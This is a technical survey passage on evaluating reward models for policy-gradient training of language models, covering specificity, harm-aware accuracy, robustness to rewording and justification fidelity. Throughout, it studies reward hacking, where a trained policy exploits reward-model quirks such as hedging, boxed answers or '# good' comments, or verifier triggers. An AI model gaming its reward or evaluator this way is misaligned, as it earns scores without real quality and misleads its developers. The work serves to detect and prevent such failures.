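The experiment shows that a policy can exploit a reward model's preference between equally good answers until the policy's actual performance suffers. The team made the preference for hedging weaker than the preference for correct answers, as the theory assumes, so the experiment does not show how well clustering works when the two preferences are equally strong.

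#### Four public reward models

The team also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the four reward models from the Ties test. Half of the 60,000 prompts came from instruction-following and mathematics datasets, and half came from WildChat. Training used GRPO with eight answers per prompt, two strengths of KL penalty and three runs per condition. They then tested the policies on IFEval (instruction following), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics).

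Clustering gave significantly better results in 10 of 24 comparisons and significantly worse results in none. The team judged significance by the standard deviation across runs. Ten differences in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance, but the 24 comparisons come from only eight pairs of training conditions, because each policy contributes three test results.

The criterion also misses one serious failure. With Skywork V2 and the stronger KL penalty, the average MATH score fell from 51.6 without clustering to 33.4 with it. One of the three clustered runs collapsed and answered the worked examples in the test prompt instead of the actual question. That run raised the standard deviation to 28 points, so the 18-point drop did not count as significant. The team saw the same kind of collapse when training on the original scores, so clustering may not have caused it.

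Some of the gains came from reducing the harm done by training. With GRM and the weaker penalty, clustering raised the final MATH score from 39.5 to 45.9, but the policy had scored 47.2 before training.

These results support trying clustering when training on the original scores harms the policy. They do not establish that specificity predicts which reward model will train the best policy, because the study compares only four reward models, which also differ in discriminative ability. In a comment on the paper's Hugging Face page, Viswanathan and colleagues say only that oversensitivity "might be an answer" to what makes a reward model a bad teacher.

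### What grouping can discard

Using fewer levels can also remove real differences in quality. Suppose there are two quality levels, and the spurious part of the score is normally distributed with a standard deviation half the gap between them. The original scores put 92% of unequal pairs in the right order and 8% in the wrong order. With an ideal cut-off between the levels, 71% of pairs are in the right order, 27% are tied and 2.5% are in the wrong order. Discretization therefore removes most of the reversals, but also about a fifth of the correct comparisons.

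Viswanathan and colleagues prove that, in this two-level setting, the ideal cut-off always improves the average of discriminative ability and specificity. The average weights both measures equally, which may not match their importance in training. It also counts a tie between a good and a bad answer as a complete failure to discriminate, just like a reversal, although a reversal does more harm.

Clustering adds two distortions. Numbering the clusters with consecutive whole numbers discards the distances between them, so a terrible answer may end up only one level below a mediocre one. The clusters also depend on which other answers the policy sampled. With $\Delta = 10$ and little noise, scores of 6 and 13 share a cluster if they are the only two. If a third answer scores 0, the method groups 6 with 0 and leaves 13 on its own.

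IFEval, GSM8K and MATH are poorly suited to detecting such losses because their answers are mostly either right or wrong. A developer who wants better prose or more useful advice may need the finer distinctions that discretization removes. The paper acknowledges that discretization could slow learning and lower a policy's peak ability.

### Who decides that two answers are equal

Even the claim that the Wimbledon answers are equally good is open to dispute. Naming any of the six winners satisfies the literal request, but many users would probably expect a singles champion. Whether answers are equally good always depends on a standard, which the tester should write down before looking at any scores.

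An even split among annotators doesn't show that two answers are equally good, because half may strongly prefer a brief answer and the other half a detailed one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced disagreements in preference datasets to ten sources in *Diverging Preferences*, grouped into four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and annotation errors. Only some of these sources suggest that the answers are interchangeable. Annotators should therefore be able to mark a pair as equal, and the tester should separate pairs that most annotators mark this way from pairs on which they disagree.

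A program can identify several correct solutions to a mathematics or coding problem, but some may be clearer than others. Incorrect answers vary too, from those with a small slip to nonsense. Evaluations should therefore report specificity separately for good and bad answers. Mistaken labels also limit the specificity a reward model can reach. If 10% of the pairs labeled equal actually differ in quality, a model that correctly separates them can reach at most 90%.

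### Setting the tolerance

A fixed tolerance on the original scores doesn't work for comparing reward models. A gap of 3 is small for Skywork V1 but far larger than the whole range of ArmoRM's Wimbledon scores. Rescaling each prompt's scores solves this but makes the result depend on the worst answer in the set. Suppose two correct answers score 5 and 4 and an incorrect one scores 0. The gap between the correct answers is 20% of the range, so they count as different at a tolerance of 10%. Adding an incorrect answer that scores −10 reduces the gap to 7% of the range, so they now count as tied.

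A fairer comparison holds discriminative ability constant instead. For each reward model, the tester finds the largest tolerance that keeps discriminative ability at 95%, then reports specificity at that tolerance. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant does not change the result. In the uniform-noise example, this tolerance is 0.32 and specificity is 53%. A reward model that cannot reach 95% even at zero tolerance has a ranking problem, which the tester should address first.

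Even if a reward model scores equally good answers within a chosen tolerance of each other, GRPO normalization magnifies the remaining gaps, however small, when training uses the original scores. Only exact ties prevent this, so scores counted as equal in the test must also be made equal during training.

### How to run the test

1. Choose at least 100 prompts from the intended application that allow several good answers. For each, collect about four equally good answers and three worse ones, preferably from the policy that will be trained.
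2. Ask at least three annotators to compare the answers under the written standard, with "equal" as an option. Show each pair in both orders across annotators, and remove pairs without clear agreement.
3. Score the answers with every candidate reward model. Use half of the prompts to set each model's tolerance at 95% discriminative ability.
4. Report both measures on the other half, along with the tolerance. Average within each prompt first, so that prompts with many answers do not dominate, and calculate the uncertainty across prompts, because pairs from the same prompt share answers.
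5. Check whether the gaps between equally good answers follow length, hedging, tone or the language model that wrote them.
6. If training will use clustered scores, repeat the measurements on those scores and count how many unequal pairs are tied or reversed.

No study has established a minimum acceptable specificity, but the tester can use specificity to choose among reward models with similar accuracy on the policy's own answers. The check in step 5 deserves more weight than the overall figure, because a policy can exploit a reward model's preference for longer or more hedged answers on every prompt, whereas a preference for Djokovic over Cabal affects only one prompt.

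## Counting ranking errors by the harm they do in training

Ranking accuracy counts every misordered pair as one error, and discriminative ability does the same with a tolerance added. But these errors do not all affect policy gradient training equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found that some wrong scores slow training, some make almost no difference, and some speed it up. They used this classification to build a version of accuracy that does not penalize errors unlikely to do harm.

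### How an answer gains probability

The analysis uses a linear softmax policy with parameter vector $\theta$. Each answer $y$ has a fixed feature vector $\phi(y)$ and a logit $\langle \phi(y), \theta\rangle$, and its probability is proportional to $e^{\langle \phi(y), \theta\rangle}$. An answer becomes more likely when its logit grows faster than the average logit of the policy's answers.

Let $A(z)$ be the advantage of answer $z$ under the proxy reward. The gradient of the expected proxy reward is the sum of $\pi(z)A(z)\phi(z)$ over all answers. Taking the inner product with $\phi(y)$ gives the speed at which the logit of $y$ changes:

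$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle \phi(y),\theta\rangle = \pi(y)\,A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z \neq y} \pi(z)\,A(z)\,\langle \phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle.$$

The first term is the answer's own contribution, its probability times its advantage. The sum is the effect of the other answers. Raising an answer with similar features also raises $y$, while raising one whose features point in the opposite direction lowers it. In a tabular policy all feature vectors are perpendicular, so only the first term remains.

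The analysis covers a single prompt without a KL penalty and, like the theory of reward variance, assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. In a real language model, the features change during training, and training on one prompt affects the others. The theory is therefore a guide to which errors to look for, but experiments are needed to measure how much they matter.

The formula leads to five kinds of error:

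| Wrong score | Condition | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Below the policy's average score | The answer is not the best one available | Benign |
| Any wrong score | The policy almost never writes the answer | Benign |
| Low score for a mediocre answer | The policy writes it more often than the best answer | Beneficial |
| Score above the best answer's for a bad answer | – | Harmful: can cause reward hacking |
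| Middling score for a bad answer | The policy writes it more often than the best answer | Harmful: can stall training |

### Errors that make little difference

An answer that scores below the policy's average has a negative advantage, so its own contribution pushes its logit down. The average proxy reward never falls during this idealized training, so the push stays negative. It therefore hardly matters how far below the average a bad answer scores, or whether two such answers are in the wrong order. An error does matter, however, if the reward model scores the best answer below the average, because training then suppresses that answer. A low-scoring answer's logit can also rise if its features closely resemble those of a high-scoring one.

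Wrong scores for improbable answers have little effect on training because the formula multiplies each advantage by the answer's probability. Shang and colleagues prove that if the proxy and the ground truth differ only on a sufficiently rare set of answers, training on either for a given time produces nearly the same policy. But the set must be very rare. Suppose the longest feature vector has length 1, the proxy is wrong by at most 2, and the two policies may differ by at most 1% in total variation distance. For ten training steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the answers with wrong scores must start with a combined probability below about one in two million. This limit shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. A rare answer with a very high score may therefore do no harm early in training but come to dominate the policy's answers later.

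Research on verifiers, the programs or models that mark answers right or wrong, gives similar results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong acceptances may cause a plateau or collapse if the policy can learn to trigger them, sometimes even when they are rare at first. It describes controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the damage tracked the initial frequency of the trigger, the feature that caused wrong acceptances, multiplied by its advantage, much as in the logit formula. A verifier that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced the policy's success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because its advantage was too small.

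Gupta and Joshi also report a code experiment with two kinds of random error, set so that theory predicted the same learning speed for both. The policy scored 14.6 when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors. The gap between the first two scores is small, but it fits the view that scoring too high usually does more harm than scoring too low.

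### Why a low score for a mediocre answer can help

A mediocre answer can score above the policy's average. If the policy writes it often, its probability times its advantage may exceed that of the best answer. In that case, training first moves the policy toward the mediocre answer.

Shang and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated policy that has five possible answers. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and three bad ones −1. The policy starts by writing the mediocre answer half the time and the best answer 5%, 10% or 15% of the time, with the rest divided equally among the bad answers. The team trained it once on the true rewards and once on altered rewards that also gave the mediocre answer −1. The formula gives these initial logit speeds for the 5% case:

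| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Logit speed, true rewards | Logit speed, altered rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad answer | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre answer's logit grows eight times as fast as the best answer's. The policy's average logit also grows faster than the best answer's (0.135 against 0.05), so the best answer becomes less likely at first. In the simulation, the policy trained on the true rewards concentrated on the mediocre answer and stayed near it for a long time, while the policy trained on the altered rewards moved directly toward the best answer. The rarer the best answer was at the start, the larger the difference in training time. The same pattern appeared when the team estimated gradients from sampled answers.

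Choosing by reward variance on the initial policy would have led to the wrong choice here, because the variance is 0.82 with the true rewards and only 0.19 with the altered ones. The true rewards lose their variance later, once the policy writes little except the mediocre answer. A very short training run would also be misleading, because with the altered rewards the policy's average true reward falls slightly at first. This happens because the policy starts writing fewer mediocre answers before it has learned to write the best one.

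Shang and colleagues also prove that the difference in training time can be arbitrarily large. If the best answer has initial probability $p$, training takes at least a constant times $p^{-14/13}$ on the true rewards and at most a constant times $p^{-1}$ on the altered ones. Making the best answer a million times rarer only triples the guaranteed ratio between the two times. The theorem's conditions are also narrow. For the rewards in the simulation, the best answer must start with a probability below about one in a million and the bad answers with a combined probability of 4 to 8%, so the policy already gives the mediocre answer more than nine times in ten. The simulation is better evidence that a policy can fall into the trap from a more balanced start.

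Whether a low score for a mediocre answer helps or hurts training can depend on how similar that answer is to the best one. If the two have opposing features, the policy stalls longer on the mediocre answer and in some cases never moves past it. If their features are very similar, making the mediocre answer more likely also makes the best one more likely, so a low score for the mediocre answer can keep the policy from ever reaching the best. For example, a proof with one small gap may be a step toward a complete proof, but a vague, safe reply may lead the policy away from a specific, useful one.

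The benefit is also limited to policy gradient. In best-of-4 sampling from the untrained policy, choosing by the true rewards would give an average quality of 0.76. Choosing by the altered rewards would give only 0.14, because when the best answer is missing from the sample, they cannot distinguish the mediocre answer from the bad ones.

### Two ways to do harm

The familiar harmful error is giving a bad answer the highest score. Maximizing the proxy reward can then lead the policy to produce that answer, which is reward hacking.

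The other harmful error is the mediocre-answer trap with a bad answer in place of the mediocre one. Suppose the answer with a proxy reward of 0.8 in the simulation is actually as bad as the three others. The best answer still has the highest proxy reward, so there is no incentive to settle on the bad one permanently, but the policy keeps producing it for a long time.

Ranking accuracy does not detect this error. The proxy scores the best answer above the other four, which are equally bad, so its accuracy on pairs with a better and a worse answer is 100%. A specificity test that included bad answers would reveal the problem, because the proxy scores one of them differently from the other three.

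### Partial credit for half-correct answers

Shang and colleagues tested the trap on language models using instructions that a program can check. They took 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and added to each two constraints from the IFBench benchmark, such as starting the response with a verb and starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. They trained Qwen3-1.7B using GRPO with 96 answers per prompt. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a full point only if both were met.

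When the policy initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the initial success rates were similar, both rewards tended to work well. The team found the same pattern with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct.

Suppose, for example, that 80% of answers meet only the easy constraint, 1% meet both and 19% meet neither. With partial credit, the average reward is 0.41. Probability times advantage is 0.072 for the half-correct answers and 0.0059 for the fully correct ones, so training reinforces the half-correct answers about 12 times as strongly. With the all-or-nothing reward, only fully correct answers have a positive advantage.

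The all-or-nothing reward is less reliable when full success is rare. In the main experiment with unequal constraints, the policy trained on it learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. If one answer in 1,000 is fully correct, 91% of groups of 96 contain no fully correct answer and so give the policy no signal. With some other pairs of unequal constraints, the policy learned both quickly from partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. Developers should measure how often the initial policy succeeds fully and partly before choosing between the two rewards, and treat the result as a reason to test partial credit rather than reject it outright.

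### The formula for harm-aware accuracy

Applying the full classification to a reward model would require the true quality of every answer. Preference data only show which answer is better. Harm-aware accuracy uses the part of the classification that a developer can check without knowing the true quality, namely whether a rejected answer scores below the policy's average. For a dataset $\mathcal{S}$ with one preferred answer $y^+$ and $K$ rejected answers $y_k^-$ per prompt, it is

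$$\text{HAcc} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{\mathcal{S}} \mathbb{1}\left[\max_k r(x,y_k^-) < \max\left\{r(x,y^+),\, \bar V(x)\right\}\right].$$

Here $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of the initial policy's answers to the prompt. Shang and colleagues estimated it from ten answers. Without $\bar V(x)$, the formula is ordinary ranking accuracy.

Suppose that the policy's average score for a prompt is 0.5:

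| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Ranking accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | Error | Forgiven |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Error | Error |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | Correct | Correct |

In the top row, both answers have negative advantages, so ranking them in the wrong order does little harm unless the preferred answer is the best one the policy could write. In the middle row, training pushes the policy toward the rejected answer. In the bottom row, the reward model ranks the pair correctly, but the rejected answer still scores above the average. Harm-aware accuracy does not count this as an error, though the rejected answer can stall training if it is bad and common. Harm-aware accuracy only removes penalties, so it is never lower than ranking accuracy on the same data.

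A weighted version is also meant to account for improbable answers. It multiplies each example's weight by the policy's probability for each of its answers, computed as the geometric mean of the token probabilities to avoid a bias against long answers. But the geometric mean removes most of the differences in probability that the weights should capture. If it is 0.5 for one 200-token answer and 0.4 for another, the policy is about $10^{19}$ times more likely to write the first, but the first answer's weight is only 25% larger.

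### How well it predicts training results

The test used four policies and 13 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. For every combination, Shang and colleagues ran RLOO three times on UltraFeedback prompts, with four answers per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.01. They computed the accuracies on 500 of the training prompts. ArmoRM served as the ground truth for labeling the better answer in each test pair and for measuring how much the policy improved.

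They judged each measure by its Spearman correlation with the improvement and by its selection regret, the percentage of the best achievable improvement that a developer loses by choosing the reward model with the highest value on that measure:

$$\text{regret} = 100 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}}}.$$

For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the best reward model raised the ground-truth reward by 0.374 and the most accurate one raised it by 0.278, a regret of 26%. A regret above 100% means the chosen reward model made the policy worse.

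The table gives values recalculated from the published results for each reward model, with correlations rounded to one decimal place. The "forgiven" column is the average share of ranking errors that harm-aware accuracy does not count.

| Policy | Forgiven | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Correlation, harm-aware weighted | Regret, accuracy | Regret, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
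| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 45% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 20% | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 11% | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | under 1% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Shang and colleagues conclude that harm-aware accuracy typically predicts better than ranking accuracy, although no correlation reaches 0.4 before rounding. The improvement comes almost entirely from the two Llama policies. For OLMo-2-1B-SFT, the correlation barely changes and the regret is higher. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, harm-aware accuracy still counts nearly every misranked pair as an error, because the rejected answer scored above the average of the base model's own answers. Weighting by answer probability helps for OLMo-2-1B-SFT but not for the other policies.

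The regret figures also depend on very small differences. The same two reward models are the top two for every policy, and for the first three policies in the table, their harm-aware accuracy differs by one to four prompts out of 500. With 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant.

#### A failure that neither measure detects

The clearest failure involves internlm2-1_8b-reward, whose ranking accuracy of 82.8% is slightly above the average of the 13 reward models. Training with it gave the best result for OLMo-2-1B-SFT but lowered the ground-truth reward of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.945. A GPT model that compared answers from before and after training preferred the trained Llama policy's answers only 0.9% of the time. Harm-aware accuracy for that policy was 85.0%, also close to the average, so it did not predict the drop either.

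#### Other test sets and another ground truth

Accuracies on RewardBench 2 were worse predictors than accuracies on the training prompts, and their correlations were negative. Choosing by RewardBench 2 accuracy would have selected the same reward model for all four policies, with a regret of 24 to 28% for three of them. The leaderboard's top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, came 12th of 13 for both Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-SFT. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest listed score (30.6), came second for both. A low leaderboard score therefore does not reliably rule out a reward model. It is still a reason for caution, since the models with flipped labels in Malik and colleagues' experiments trained poor policies.

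The upper limit of 0.4 applies to the main experiment. The team repeated it for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the leading Skywork model as the ground truth. The published correlations were then 0.76 for ranking accuracy and 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy. Part of the increase is probably because five of the 13 reward models belong to the same Skywork series as the ground truth, and those five gave the best training results. Among the other eight, the correlations are about 0.5 and 0.7. How well accuracy predicts training results therefore depends heavily on what is used as the ground truth, and a developer cannot assume that either set of figures will apply to human judgments.

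### Repairing accuracy or replacing it

The main experiment's conditions favored accuracy, because it tested accuracy on the training prompts and used the same ground truth to label the pairs and measure the outcome. Random variation between training runs is also unlikely to explain the weak correlations. For OLMo-2-1B-SFT, repeated runs with the same reward model had a standard deviation of about 0.01 or less, while improvements ranged from 0.212 to 0.281 across reward models, so accuracy missed real differences between them.

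Shang and colleagues suggest two reasons: rankings contain only coarse information about the ground truth, and test sets often lack the relevant prompts and answers. Better test data could solve the second problem without a new measure. The experiment used pairs of existing UltraFeedback answers, most of which the policies would be unlikely to write, and the comparison did not include accuracy on the policy's own answers. Ordinary accuracy on better-chosen pairs might therefore have predicted as well as the harm-aware version.

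The lack of information in rankings is harder to fix. A preference label shows which of two answers is better, but not whether the better one is excellent or merely less bad, and the classification of errors depends on this. Evaluators should forgive an error if both answers are poor, but not if the preferred answer is the best the policy can write. Viswanathan and colleagues replace accuracy with discriminative ability and specificity, which requires richer labels because annotators must also identify answers of equal quality.

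Absolute grades would allow a more direct test. A developer could sample answers from the policy, have annotators grade each as good, mediocre or bad, and calculate what share of the total positive advantage goes to bad answers. Common answers would count for more because they would be sampled more often. In the simulation where the answer scored 0.8 is actually bad, this share is 89%, even though ranking accuracy is 100%. Nobody has compared this measure with training results, so developers should use it to find specific errors and not to rank similar candidates.

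Harm-aware accuracy is still worth calculating when a developer already has labeled pairs and scored samples from the policy, because it takes almost no extra work. The developer should report the share of forgiven errors with it. If that share is close to zero, as for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the measure adds almost no information beyond ranking accuracy. If it is large, the developer should read a sample of the forgiven pairs to check that the reward model is not giving low scores to the best answers. The developer should not choose between two reward models based on a lead of one or two points on either measure.

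## Checking that correct rankings survive rewording and rest on sound reasons

In every mathematics pair in RewardBench, the correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect one puts it under an "# Answer" heading. A reward model that based its scores only on the box would therefore have perfect ranking accuracy and harm-aware accuracy on these pairs. A policy trained on those scores could then earn high rewards by putting wrong answers in boxes, which is a simple case of reward hacking. Developers therefore need to know what a reward model responds to as well as how often it is right.

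### Changing the words but not the order

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, swapped the two formats, so that the incorrect solutions had the box. Accuracy on these pairs fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. The swap is one of 28 changes they made to RewardBench, all meant to leave the better answer better:

| Change | What happens to the text | Could a policy do this to its answers? |
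|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A language model rewrites the prompt and both answers | Yes |
| Typos | Letters are missing, swapped or replaced by neighbors on the keyboard | Yes, but it rarely would |
| Swapped format | The two mathematics solutions exchange answer formats | Yes |
| Misleading comments | Each line of the correct program ends in "# bad", each line of the incorrect one in "# good" | Yes |
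| Appended code | Each program is followed by the other one, which never runs | Yes |
| Text to ignore | The prompt also contains the chosen answer and an instruction to ignore it | No |

The last column matters for training because a policy controls its answers but not its prompts. It can exploit a reward model that gives extra credit for "# good" comments. It can't exploit sensitivity to stray text in the prompt, but that sensitivity makes the reward model unreliable for some users' questions.

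Wu and colleagues tested seven reward models that output scores and three generative ones, all near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. Changing the inputs lowered accuracy for both types and at all sizes, in many cases to below 50%. Adversarial changes usually lowered it the most, but ordinary ones such as typos also caused large drops. The most accurate of the seven scoring models lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

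Most of the changes affect both answers equally, which makes the test fairer, because putting quotation marks around both answers may justify lower scores but should not change which answer is better. Some changes barely affected accuracy but shifted the scores substantially, which could still disturb policy gradient training.

The drop in accuracy can also understate how often rewording changes a ranking. Suppose a reward model ranks 90 of 100 pairs correctly. If, after rewording, it gets 10 of these wrong and 5 of the others right, accuracy falls by only 5 points, although 15 rankings have changed. Evaluators should count changes in both directions.

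#### Does a more robust reward model give better answers?

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For an answer $y$ with a human rating $s$ and a paraphrase $\tilde y$, the training loss is

$$\left(r(x,y) - s\right)^2 + \alpha\left(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\right)^2,$$

with $\alpha = 10$ in the main experiments. The team compared this regularized model with one trained in the standard way on the same ratings:

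| RewardBench section | Standard, original text | Standard, changed text | Regularized, original text | Regularized, changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The regularized model selected better answers than the standard model in best-of-64 sampling, although the standard model has higher RewardBench accuracy in every section on the original text. Fine-tuning a policy on the regularized model's selections also gave better results. Answers obtained with the regularized model won up to 59% of comparisons with those obtained with the standard model.

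This evidence supports testing robustness before choosing a reward model, but it comes from one comparison of two models. The judge was Llama 3 70B Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases used in training, so the regularized model may have learned some of the judge's preferences. Neither experiment used policy gradient methods.

#### Running the test

A developer can reuse labeled pairs, so the test needs no new preference judgments. With 500 pairs and six changes, each candidate must score 7,000 answers, including the originals. Simple programs can make most of the changes. Paraphrases require a language model, and someone should read a sample of them to check that the better answer is still better.

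In a harsher version of this test, the developer changes only the worse answer, adding a box, a confident opening or a "# good" comment, and counts how often the reward model then ranks it above the better one. A policy can make similar changes during training, so if one of them reverses the ranking of many pairs, the developer has found a specific shortcut that the policy may learn.

### Rewording only the prompt

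A reward model should rank the same answers in the same order when a user rewords a request. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 sets of four answers. The answers in each set address the same task in different styles, and a language model wrote a prompt to suit each answer. When the task is to define armed robbery, for example, one prompt is for a precise legal definition and another is for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

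If $\pi_i(p)$ is the order in which a reward model ranks the four answers for wording $p$, ranking consistency is the share of cases in which all three wordings give the same order:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[\pi_i(p_1) = \pi_i(p_2) = \pi_i(p_3)\right].$$

Four answers have 24 possible orders, so random ranking would be consistent only 0.17% of the time. The table shows some of the 24 graders that Zhou and Li tested:

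| Grader | Pairwise accuracy | Best answer ranked first | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four answers at once | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, rating each answer separately | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating each answer separately | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

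When Qwen3-235B ranks all four answers at once, it is about as accurate as the Skywork model but far less consistent. An accuracy test would not have revealed this difference.

High consistency is not enough either, because a reward model that ignored the prompt and always scored the longest answer highest would be perfectly consistent. Since each of the four answers is the right one for a different prompt, that model would get 50% of pairs right and rank the best answer first 25% of the time. Two models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, came fairly close to this pattern: they were consistent in 56% and 59% of cases, but their pairwise accuracy was only 54 to 55%.

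The measure is also stricter than most uses require. If a prompt calls for a legal definition, the order of the three unsuitable answers hardly matters, but any change in that order counts as a failure. Language models wrote all the prompts and answers. Zhou and Li did not check whether consistency predicts training results.

For a developer's own test, it is more useful to record how often rewording the prompt changes the top answer, which matters for best-of-N, and how often it changes the sign of an answer's advantage, which matters for policy gradient. With 200 prompts, three wordings of each and four policy answers per prompt, each candidate reward model produces 2,400 scores. The test needs no preference labels, but someone should check that the paraphrases have not dropped or altered a requirement.

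### Checking the reasons that a reward model gives

Generative reward models write a justification before naming the better answer, so evaluators can check the justification directly. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is upset about a failed presentation. The better answer is more sympathetic, but the reward model picks it because it has a bulleted list. The choice is right, but the same reasoning would favor an unsympathetic answer with bullets.

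The researchers became interested in justifications after comparing two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three test sets. They used each model to train Qwen3-8B with PPO, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On other evaluations, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

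#### Label accuracy and fidelity

Label accuracy is ordinary ranking accuracy on pairs. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts that come with an unsound justification. The fidelity score counts only pairs with both a correct verdict and a sound justification:

$$\text{fidelity} = \text{label accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness}).$$

On HelpSteer3, a set of preferences with written comments from human annotators, RRM-32B had a label accuracy of 74.7% and a spurious correctness of 59.0%, which gives a fidelity score of 30.6%. Qwen3-14B had a similar label accuracy, 74.1%, but a higher fidelity score, 44.5%.

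To decide whether a justification is sound, Lai and colleagues compare it with a reference. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference by combining the annotators' comments. The other two test sets have no such comments, so Gemini received the correct label and explained it. Gemini then judged each justification in three steps:

1. It identified the decisive differences between the two answers in the reference, such as a factual error.
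2. It checked whether the reward model's justification explicitly named them.
3. It accepted or rejected the justification. Vague remarks, such as that one answer is "more detailed", were not enough.

Human annotators repeated this task for 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts, and Gemini's decisions matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.90. This agreement is encouraging, but the sample is small and covers one reward model.

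Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest spurious correctness of the models tested, at 2 to 6%. Its justifications may be the best, but they were compared with references it had written. A valid justification can also differ from the reference. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a minor problem because several advanced models rarely gave justifications that Gemini rejected. Those models may simply explain preferences in similar ways.

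The written reason may not be what produced the verdict. PPO used only the verdict, as a reward of +1 if the policy's answer beat a reference answer and −1 otherwise. So poor reasons can harm the policy only if they come with wrong verdicts on the answers it writes during training.

#### What the correlations depend on

Lai and colleagues report that fidelity predicts training results far better than label accuracy. They list six trained policies and say that the analysis also includes the RRM baseline, which makes seven. They don't state the total, but seven policies fit nearly all of the published correlations. The right-hand half of the table leaves out the RRM policy and uses the published results for the other six:

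| Test set | Label accuracy, published | Fidelity, published | Label accuracy, without RRM | Fidelity, without RRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Most of the difference on HelpSteer3 comes from one reward model with ordinary accuracy, very low fidelity and a poor training result. Measuring fidelity was valuable for identifying that failure, but label accuracy was also a good predictor among the other six policies.

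R-Align, the method the paper is named after, also benefits from the metric because it trains a reward model to produce a correct verdict and a justification that a judge accepts, which is almost exactly what the fidelity score measures. Two of the seven reward models were trained with R-Align. They have the highest fidelity scores for their sizes, and they trained the best policies. The method therefore seems to work, but the result does not show that fidelity can rank reward models trained in other ways. Without these two and RRM-32B, only four policies remain, and label accuracy has a higher correlation than fidelity on all three test sets. However, four policies are too few to show that label accuracy is the better metric.

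Testing on 500 pairs requires 500 references, plus 500 justifications and 500 judgments of those justifications for each candidate. One language model should write the references and a different one should judge the justifications, and a person should check at least 50 judgments for each candidate. A failure is a correct verdict that cites formatting, length or tone when the real difference is a factual error. If a candidate keeps citing the same irrelevant feature, the developer can test whether it affects the verdicts by adding it to worse answers and seeing whether the verdicts change.

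### Judging only the pairs on which reward models disagree

Most answer pairs say little about which of two good reward models is better, because both rank them in the same order. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, therefore pay for judgments only where the models disagree most:

1. They took 1,000 prompts from six public evaluations, had a language model rewrite them to reduce contamination, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models.
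2. Ten reward models scored all 5,000 answers. The team rescaled each model's scores so that its lowest was 0 and its highest was 1.
3. For every two reward models A and B, they selected the ten answer pairs with the largest discrepancy

$$\left|\left(r_A(x,y) - r_A(x,y')\right) - \left(r_B(x,y) - r_B(x,y')\right)\right|.$$

4. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better answer in each pair. A reward model won a point when it agreed with Claude and its rival did not.
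5. A Bradley–Terry model turned the points into a ranking.

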